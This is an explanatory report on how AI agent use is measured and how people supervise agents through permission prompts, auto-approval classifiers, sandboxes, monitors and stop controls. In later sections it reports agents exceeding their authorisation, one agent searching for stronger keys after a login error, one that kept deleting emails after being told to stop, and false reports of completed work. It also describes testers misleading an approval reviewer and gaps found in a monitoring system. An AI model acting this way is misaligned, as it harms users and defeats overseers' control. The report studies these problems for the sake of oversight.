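The share of adults who use AI has also been changing. *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026), from another polling company, SSRS, put weekly use at 52% of adults in February, close to the March result, and at 65% in May. If 9% of AI users had tried an agent both times, the share of all adults who had tried one would have risen from about 4.7% to 5.9% with no change in the published percentage. New users may be less likely than earlier ones to try an agent, though, which would lower the 9% even while the number of agent users grew. A trend in the share of AI users who have tried an agent is therefore hard to interpret unless the share of adults who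 use AI is published with it.

### Asking firms and workers

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample is 1.2 million firms, and around 20,000 responded to each survey in late 2025. From November 2025 to January 2026, the survey included extra questions about AI, which the bureau analyzed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The paper found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Workers used AI for tasks in their jobs at 23% of firms, which accounted for 41% of employment. The 23% is higher than the 18% because workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not adopted it themselves.

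The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a slightly newer figure from the bureau's regular question, with 19.8% of firms using AI in the two weeks to 3 May 2026. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14% in retail.

Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role. Its February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees found that 50% used AI at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% daily (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026). Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that these figures were 52%, 30% and 15% in the second quarter. The latest figures, from August, are 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

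Even Gallup's own projects give somewhat inconsistent figures. In October, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly, based on a study that Gallup carried out with two other organisations. This is lower than Gallup's figure for people who use AI several times a week, even though those people also count as weekly users. The 28% figure may be lower because the study ran for two years and some of its answers are older.

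*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), by a Federal Reserve economist, makes the widest comparison, between the Census survey and two others. The Real-Time Population Survey asks 5,000 to 6,000 individuals whether they use generative AI for their job. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asked business executives about AI in November 2025 and received 1,032 responses. The results for the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%.

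| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result | Separate figure for agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Someone at each firm | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms | No |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI for one's job | 41% of the workforce | No |
| Business Uncertainty, language models | Executives | Generating text with a language model | 54%, weighted by employment | No |
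| Business Uncertainty, all AI | Executives | Any of seven kinds of AI | 78%, weighted by employment | No |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Employees | AI in one's role, at least a few times a year | 50% of employees | No |
| Epoch AI/Ipsos, March 2026 | Adults who used AI that week | Ever used a system that "autonomously completed tasks" | 9% of them | Yes |

The older wording of the Census question gave "virtual agents" as one of several examples of AI, alongside voice recognition. The phrase was in the survey by September 2023, before most of today's agents existed, and a yes could refer to any of the examples.

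### Why the estimates run from 18% to 78%

In a hypothetical group of ten firms, nine have ten employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 employees, 200 of whom use it.

- Counting firms, adoption is 10%.
- Counting people who work for a firm that uses AI, it is 91%.
- Counting people who use AI themselves, it is 20%.

All three figures are correct, and any of them could be reported as "AI adoption". The American economy is a less extreme case of the same pattern. Allen shows that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but have only 26.6% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and have 56.2% of the jobs. The smallest group makes up about 90% of the Census sample, which is close to its share of all firms, but only 38% of the executives' survey. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so a sample with more of them gives a higher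 rate before weighting.

Allen thinks these differences in unit and sample are probably the biggest reason for the spread. That seems right for the gap between 41% and 54%, since a figure weighted by employment counts every employee of a firm that has adopted AI, including those who never use it. It is less convincing for the gap between 18% and 78%. Allen's comparison doesn't include the Census Bureau's own weighted figure, and in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighting only raises 18% to 32%. Even among the bureau's firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% reported using AI in spring 2026, while the executives' survey gives 69.4% without employment weights. So two surveys that estimate nearly the same thing in the same winter, the share of workers whose employer uses AI, still differ by 46 points after weighting.

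A third estimate comes from Gallup's February survey, in which 41% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools to improve its practices. The estimates are therefore 32% from firms' own answers, 41% from employees' and 78% from executives'.

Much of the remaining gap is probably due to wording. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list: autonomous vehicles, data processing with machine learning, image processing, robotics, text generation, visual content, and other. The list helps them remember what their firms use, and a factory with a few robots or a bank with old fraud-detection software can answer yes. The Census Bureau asks a single general question. That question used to be narrower, covering only AI used "in producing goods or services", and the rate in September 2025 works out at just under 10%. After the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions"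 in November, the rate was about 18%. In manufacturing it rose by 159%. Some of the overall increase may be real growth, but the rate nearly doubled in three months, just as the question changed, so most of the increase is due to the new wording.

Survey results also depend on who answers. About 10% or 11% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Executives should know more, but Allen points out that they may also feel pressure to report using AI as proof of efficiency.

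The reference period explains more of the spread in figures for workers than in figures for firms. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. Gallup's figures fall similarly, from 50% for use at least a few times a year to 13% for daily use, and a newspaper could accurately report either one.

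None of these figures measures the use of agents. A firm that uses no AI has no official agents, so the Census figure is a rough upper limit on the share of firms that have adopted them, though not on the share with an employee who runs one unofficially. The survey gives little indication of how far below that limit the true share is, because workers' main uses of generative AI were writing, analysing documents and searching for information, all of which a chatbot can do.

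Some polls about agents in business are much weaker than these. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a consultant's paper on measuring AI use inside companies, examines Gartner's prediction that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner's announcement cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which is not a sample of companies. The poll was also about investment, and Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at the 40%.

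### Counting users

Records of what software did don't rely on people's memory or their understanding of a question, but they have other problems, and one kind of record can't substitute for another. *The AI Agent Race At the Top of the Stretch* (2026), a comparison of coding agents for the analyst firm Futurum, treats model traffic, adoption by developers and use by large companies as separate measures. Claude Code leads on several measures of adoption by developers, while GitHub Copilot's strength is its enormous distribution.

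Developers of agents usually publish the number of active users, but a person can count as active after very little use. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard for companies counts anyone who performed at least one intentional action in the previous 28 days, according to Young. Microsoft also has a stricter category, habitual users, for people who used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Young also cites ActivTrak, a company that monitors office computers, which found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week.

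Time spent can understate the use of agents, because a person may need two minutes to give an agent a job that takes it all night. The estimated size of the jobs is more informative, but the share of users counted depends on the cut-off. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual Codex users made a request estimated at more than eight hours of work, 70.2% made one estimated at more than one hour, and 80.6% made one estimated at more than half an hour.

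User counts also miss some people and count others more than once. Someone who changes a flight by talking to an airline's voice agent doesn't appear among the users of the company that made the underlying model. A programmer who runs Claude Code at work and Codex at home is one user for Anthropic and one for OpenAI, and may be two for OpenAI if she also has a work account there. Adding up the companies' totals would give too many people.

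The number of users differs from the number of agents because some people run several at once. In June, more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, according to OpenAI's records. The user count may also include people who only use Codex as a chatbot.

The best single indicator of scale is still OpenAI's latest figure of more than 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work in September 2026. That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week. The American survey result is of the same order of magnitude, which is mildly reassuring, but the match may be a coincidence because the survey covers any past use in one country, while OpenAI counts weekly users worldwide.

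Spending measures how heavily people use agents, not how many people use them. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists an October 2026 finding that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The number of researchers cannot have grown that fast. Heavy users can drive up such a total, as they can with Codex's share of output.

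### Traces on GitHub

Coding agents often leave marks in the projects they work on. On GitHub, programmers record changes to code as commits and propose changes to a shared project through pull requests. By default, Claude Code lists Claude as a co-author of its commits. Some other agents open pull requests from their own accounts. Many projects also contain a file of instructions for agents, such as AGENTS.md. Anyone can search public projects for these marks, so people outside the AI companies can measure agent use frequently and at little expense, and can check published figures.

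Such a search counts only public changes that carry a label. It misses private projects, and so most of the code that businesses write. It also misses an agent's code if the user switches off the co-author line or commits the code under her own name. Work other than code isn't counted either, including the office tasks that now make up most of the use of Claude Cowork. All of these omissions lower the figure.

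Other features of the data push the count up. An agent asked to fix one bug may make a dozen commits and then open a pull request, so adding commits and pull requests together counts the same job thirteen times. Copies of a project include its whole history, so the same commits can be counted again in each copy. One person running several agents overnight can produce more commits than an office full of people. An instruction file shows only that someone once prepared the project for an agent.

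The errors don't cancel out predictably, and they change over time. If a new version of a popular agent stopped adding its label, measured use would drop suddenly, even if actual use hadn't changed. GitHub data are good evidence that agents contribute to a great deal of public code, and can show which kinds of project accept their changes. But the data are a poor guide to how many programmers use agents, and they don't cover people who aren't programmers.

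### Downloads and visits to websites

Tool downloads, which Stein used to study what agents can do, are an even weaker measure of the number of users. Download counts omit tools that run on their makers' own computers and include every repeat download by automated systems. Stein found that action tools reached 65% of downloads, but this share describes only the mix of tools and could be the same with ten thousand users or ten million.

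Website traffic is a more direct measure of what agents for the general public do. A site, or a company that protects many sites from attack, can count requests from agents if it can recognise them, but only some agents identify themselves. An agent that works in the user's own browser can look almost exactly like the user. A report on "AI traffic" may also combine agents with other automated visitors, especially the crawlers that collect pages for search engines or for training models.

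The traveller who asked an agent to move her flight to Friday shows why web traffic is a distorted measure of agent use. The agent loads at least five pages on the airline's site, and each may trigger dozens of requests for images and scripts, so one errand can produce a hundred or more requests. If the agent moves the calendar entry and emails the hotel through connectors, no website records a visit for either task. If she had asked a chatbot for help and then done everything herself, the airline would have recorded much the same traffic and attributed it to a human.

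Traffic figures also depend on whose sites are in the sample. For example, a company that mostly protects online shops will mostly see agents that are shopping. Growth rates for agent traffic, like those for Codex, can mislead because both started from almost nothing.

### What a better count would need

Two inexpensive changes could fix the main faults of the March question. Pollsters could ask all adults, whether or not they had used AI that week, and could describe the behaviour instead of relying on the word "agent". The question might read, "In the past seven days, did an AI service do something for you, such as send a message, change a file or place an order, without your carrying out each step?" They could ask firms the same about their own systems in a business survey. Both surveys would still depend on people noticing what their software does.

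Another method is to ask a panel of people to share their records. Epoch AI collected ChatGPT histories from 5,000 Americans on a polling company's panel, spanning December 2022 to December 2025. These histories cover only one product, and people willing to share their conversations may not be typical. Collecting records of agent use in the same way could link what people say they use to what the software did, which no existing measure can do.

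| Measure | Population | Latest figure | Main weakness as a measure of agent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question on agents (Epoch AI/Ipsos) | US adults who used AI that week | 9% had ever used one, about 4.5% of all adults (March 2026) | Respondents decide what counts, and the figure is old for so fast a field |
| Near-daily AI use (Epoch AI/Ipsos) | US adults | 19% (August 2026) | Mixes agents with chatbots |
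| AI use at work (Gallup) | US employees | 32% a few times a week or more, 16% daily (August 2026) | Mixes agents with chatbots |
| AI use by firms (Census Bureau) | US firms | 19.8% (two weeks to 3 May 2026) | Counts a corner shop and a bank equally, with no figure for agents |
| AI use by employers (Atlanta Fed) | US workforce, by employer | 78% (November 2025) | Counts every employee of a firm that uses any of seven kinds of AI |
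| Developers' user counts | Weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, worldwide | Over 35 million (September 2026) | Includes chatbot-style use, and totals from different companies overlap |
| Labelled changes on GitHub | Public code projects | No standard count | Misses private code and unlabelled work, and counts one job many times |
| Tool downloads | Public MCP servers with download data | 65% of downloads were of action tools (February 2026) | Shows the mix of tools, not the number of users |
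| Agent visits to websites | Sites that a given company monitors | No standard count | Misses agents that look like people, and counts requests instead of errands |

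## How much do people let agents do on their own?

People usually let an agent work alone only briefly. In the best data, from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, although one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 40 minutes. Users have since given agents more autonomy, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began letting a second model approve an agent's actions for the user. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programmers, who can usually test an agent's work and undo it.

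### Two partial views

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy combines two sets of records, one of which comes from Claude Code. Because Anthropic runs Claude Code, it can follow a whole session and see how long Claude worked, when it stopped and whether the user stopped it. But these records cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

The other set comes from the public API, the interface through which thousands of customers connect their own agents to Claude. It covers far more kinds of work. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and examined each one separately, along with the instructions and conversation that came with it. The sample can therefore show what share of actions looked risky or supervised, but not how long an agent ran or what its actions added up to. Long coding jobs also count for more than short tasks, because an agent that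 edits files two hundred times has two hundred chances of appearing in the sample, while one that books a table in three calls has three.

Claude did the classifying, as in Anthropic's later study of Claude Code sessions. It judged how complex a task was, how risky an action was and whether a person was involved, and Anthropic could check these labels only against internal data. Software can time turns directly, so turn lengths don't have this weakness.

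### Short turns and a long tail

A turn starts when a person gives the agent input and ends when the agent stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

The change was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic offers two possible reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

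Turn length is only a rough measure of independence. A faster model finishes sooner, and subagents can do several parts of a job at once, so turns can get shorter while the agent does just as much on its own. A program that hangs makes a turn longer even though no one has given the agent more freedom.

### From approving to interrupting

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

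Anthropic thinks both increases occur because users keep supervising agents as they gain experience, but do it differently. A newcomer who approves every command has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong.

That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the numbers. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

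Few of the interruptions seem to have been about danger. Claude classified 500,000 of them, and the most common reasons were that users were supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%) or found Claude slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 203 developers surveyed in August and September. Of these, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

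Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These stops protect users who aren't watching, but only if the model recognises that it is unsure. Anthropic couldn't establish whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

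### Eight thousand irreversible actions in a million

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. For 73%, a human appeared to be in the loop, meaning a person who approves, checks or can redirect the agent's actions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

That last share amounts to 8,000 irreversible actions in every million. Most are probably harmless, since even an ordinary email to a customer counts. But if one in a hundred were a mistake, a million tool calls would include 80 mistakes that nobody could undo. Agents make far more than a million calls, since Anthropic drew nearly that many just as a sample.

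The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads human writing, although nobody is steering it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

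People also appeared to be less involved in harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step is less practical when a task has more steps.

Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most groups scored low for risk. One of the riskiest groups, hiding code that steals access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for an activity that can lose money permanently. Anthropic recommends using the scores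 only to compare actions.

### After February

No developer has repeated these measurements, but newer figures suggest that people are giving agents more independence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands through, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

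On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a model checks the agent's actions and the user sees few prompts. In late October, the company began extending this default to most Claude apps on those plans. The approval rates from February predate these changes, and new users who keep the default settings no longer approve each step.

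Codex users are increasingly running tasks in parallel, which leaves them less attention for each one. According to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets*, about half of users had more than one task running at the same time on a given day, up from less than a third in mid-April 2026.

### Can agents handle more than people allow?

Anthropic concluded that models could handle significantly more autonomy than people let them exercise, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". One reason was that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Another was that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

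The study also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that this figure and the 42 minutes measure different things.

| | Turn length in Claude Code | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time? | The agent's | A skilled person's, for the same task |
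| Does the agent have to succeed? | No, failed and interrupted turns count | Yes, half the time |
| Setting | Real work, with questions and interruptions | Test tasks, with no human help and no real consequences |
| Figure | About 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile | Nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 |

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR arrives at its figure. METR runs a model around eight times on each task and times people doing the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person takes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Anthropic's data measures how long the agent works, so an agent that finished a five-hour job in 20 minutes would add only 20 minutes. A 42-minute turn could cover work that would take a person more than five hours.

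The five-hour figure is rough. In March, METR (2026) noted that only about 230 tasks covered the range from one second to over 20 hours. It also noted that the uncertainty was often a factor of two in both directions, which would put the true figure between about two and a half and ten hours. METR had already acknowledged in a January update that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models.

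Agents' turns may be short because the tasks are small, not because users are holding the agents back. Fixing a typing error, for example, doesn't take an hour of autonomous work. OpenAI's records of Codex requests show that people do hand over large jobs when they have them. Users also have little reason to leave an agent alone with a task if its success rate is 50%, unless failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

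A proper test would give agents the same tasks under close and loose supervision and compare the results. Anthropic's internal figures don't provide this comparison, because the models, the product and the staff's skill all changed between August and December.

Wu and colleagues provide some indirect support for an overhang. They asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Testing got a high rating from 53% of developers and planning from 34%. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%, and the rest had no single identifiable source. If developers set autonomy by how well agents do each activity, the activity should matter much more. So some developers are probably more cautious than they need to be, but others may give agents too much autonomy.

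An agent that can work for hours isn't necessarily safe to leave unsupervised for that long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after failures that its tests hadn't caught. It restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's training, monitoring whole runs and giving users more control. Some overhang probably existed in February for ordinary programming, where mistakes do little harm. Nobody has measured its size, and the newer defaults will have reduced it.

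### Seven ways to supervise an agent

Users and developers can limit an agent before it starts, check it while it works, or review what it did. Most products combine several methods.

| Method | What it can prevent | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | An unwanted action, if the user notices it | Attention at every prompt, and an agent that sits idle until she answers |
| Restricted credentials | Anything beyond the rights of the account or key that the agent uses | Setting up a separate account, and jobs that fail for lack of access |
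| Sandbox (a closed computing environment) | Damage to files and systems outside it | Configuration, and exceptions for tasks that need the internet |
| Automated approval | Many dangerous actions, without waiting for a person | Extra computing, some false alarms and some misses |
| Activity log | Nothing at the time, but it helps people find and repair damage | Time to read it |
| Monitoring | Harm that builds up over many steps, if someone reacts in time | Privacy, computing and staff to handle alerts |
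| Stop control | Any further damage | Someone has to be watching |

For the traveller with the Thursday flight, a restricted credential might be a payment card with a low limit. The agent could still pick the wrong flight, but it couldn't pay for an upgrade to first class.

### Approving without reading

Permission prompts depend entirely on the person who answers them, and Claude Code users approve almost all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Users may still be reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but people can dislike a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a routine command.

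Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, and people might do better when protecting their own projects. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been those who clicked fastest.

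People outside software did better in a simulation of everyday errands, but still let through many actions that overreached. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve each action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

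| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. In the group with model screening, the model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

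Yan defines overreach strictly, counting even a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Among people who were asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call, perhaps because they welcomed it. If the call is excluded, that group blocked 68% of overreach. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

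Developers' own accounts fit these results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 18 people. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

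Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Even a thorough code review can miss some actions, such as running a command that reads a password file, because they may leave no trace in the finished code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Neither survey had a representative sample, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

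Users can't judge some approval prompts, however carefully they read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

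### Letting another model approve

Automated approval hands the prompts to a model that doesn't get bored. In Claude Code's auto mode, the scaffold sorts each action in three steps:

1. It allows actions that only read or search, and any that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a model whose only job is to allow or block. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower second look.

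The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The quick filter alone would have missed 6.6% of those cases but wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

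In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Both missed 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, about one in ten. Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

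All these tests come from Anthropic, which benefits when people leave its agents running for longer. The tests are good evidence that automated approval works better than people who click through prompts, as they usually do, but not that it works better than a person who reads each prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI's version relies more on the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720.

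In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't catch harm done inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers sometimes misled it into approving requests.

### Limits, logs and stop controls

A sandbox or a restricted credential works even when nobody is paying attention, because the computer blocks the action regardless of the model's output. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 53% restricted what their agents could access. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment, so people seem to substitute one protection for another.

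These limits allow or block good and bad actions alike. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent also changed others. Restricting an agent's credential also fails if the agent can get to a stronger one. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other keys.

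More people want logs of agents' actions than keep them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% wanted lasting records of what agents had done, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agents' actions. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading the reasoning that agents display as they work, because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of text.

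Software can monitor agents in a person's place, following a whole run and alerting someone when the steps add up to a problem. This does not guarantee that problems will be caught. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a study by METR and Redwood Research staff published in October, found gaps in the system that OpenAI was using to watch its internal agents as of 21 July.

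Many developers count on stop controls as a last resort. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Stepping in depends on noticing the problem in time and having a control that works without the model's cooperation. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails and carried on after she told it to stop. A typed "stop" is just another message for the model to read, but a stop button in the scaffold can end the run. Claude Code's auto mode has an automatic check for when users aren't watching. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval, or shuts the agent down if there is no user to ask.

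## What can go wrong when a model acts instead of answering?

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent's mistake can take effect immediately. If the agent moving the traveller's Thursday flight wrongly assumes that changes are free, it may pay the fee and email the hotel before she looks at the screen. The harm depends heavily on what the agent can access. Misreading a date does no damage if the agent is only writing a draft, but can cost a few hundred dollars if it is filling in a payment form.

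### How errors add up over a long task

Agents also take many steps, and each one can go wrong. If every step has the same chance *p* of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It drops below half at the 69th step.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
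|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent whose error rate falls to a tenth can work about ten times as long with the same chance of making no errors. A small gain in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks practical.

Real agents don't follow this formula closely, partly because they can notice and repair their errors. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. Claude could not have spent 11 days on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem if one step in a hundred had gone permanently wrong, but the proof checker rejected faulty steps and Claude could try again. An agent can repair an error only if something reveals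 it and the step can be undone. It can't unsend an email to the wrong hotel, for example, even if it notices the mistake.

Errors are also not independent. In an extreme case, an agent might misread the request in one run out of a hundred, get every step of that run wrong, and make no other mistakes. Its average success rate would still be 99% per step, but 99% of its runs would be flawless, compared with 37% for 100-step runs if errors were independent. When errors cluster like this, more runs go perfectly, but the bad runs are worse. They are also harder to correct, because an agent that has misread the request will check its work against the same misreading. A second copy of the model may well make the same mistake when it reviews the work.

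The 37% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it shows why an agent that seems almost perfect in a short demonstration can fail often on a long job.

### Four kinds of failure

An agent working for the traveller, or for any other user, can misunderstand the request, exceed what the user authorised, cause side effects nobody asked for, or report its work inaccurately.

| Failure | What happens to her booking | What could catch it |
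|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the request | The agent moves the flight to Friday of the following week | A question about the date before it pays |
| Exceeding authorisation | She told it to ask before paying, but it pays the fee with a saved card | A card that needs her approval for each payment |
| Side effect | The change also moves a colleague who is on the same booking | A summary of everything the change affects |
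| Inaccurate report | It tells her the hotel knows, although the email bounced | A delivery record from the email system |

Even very capable models still misunderstand tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In a separate, open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue, which is a subtler kind of misunderstanding.

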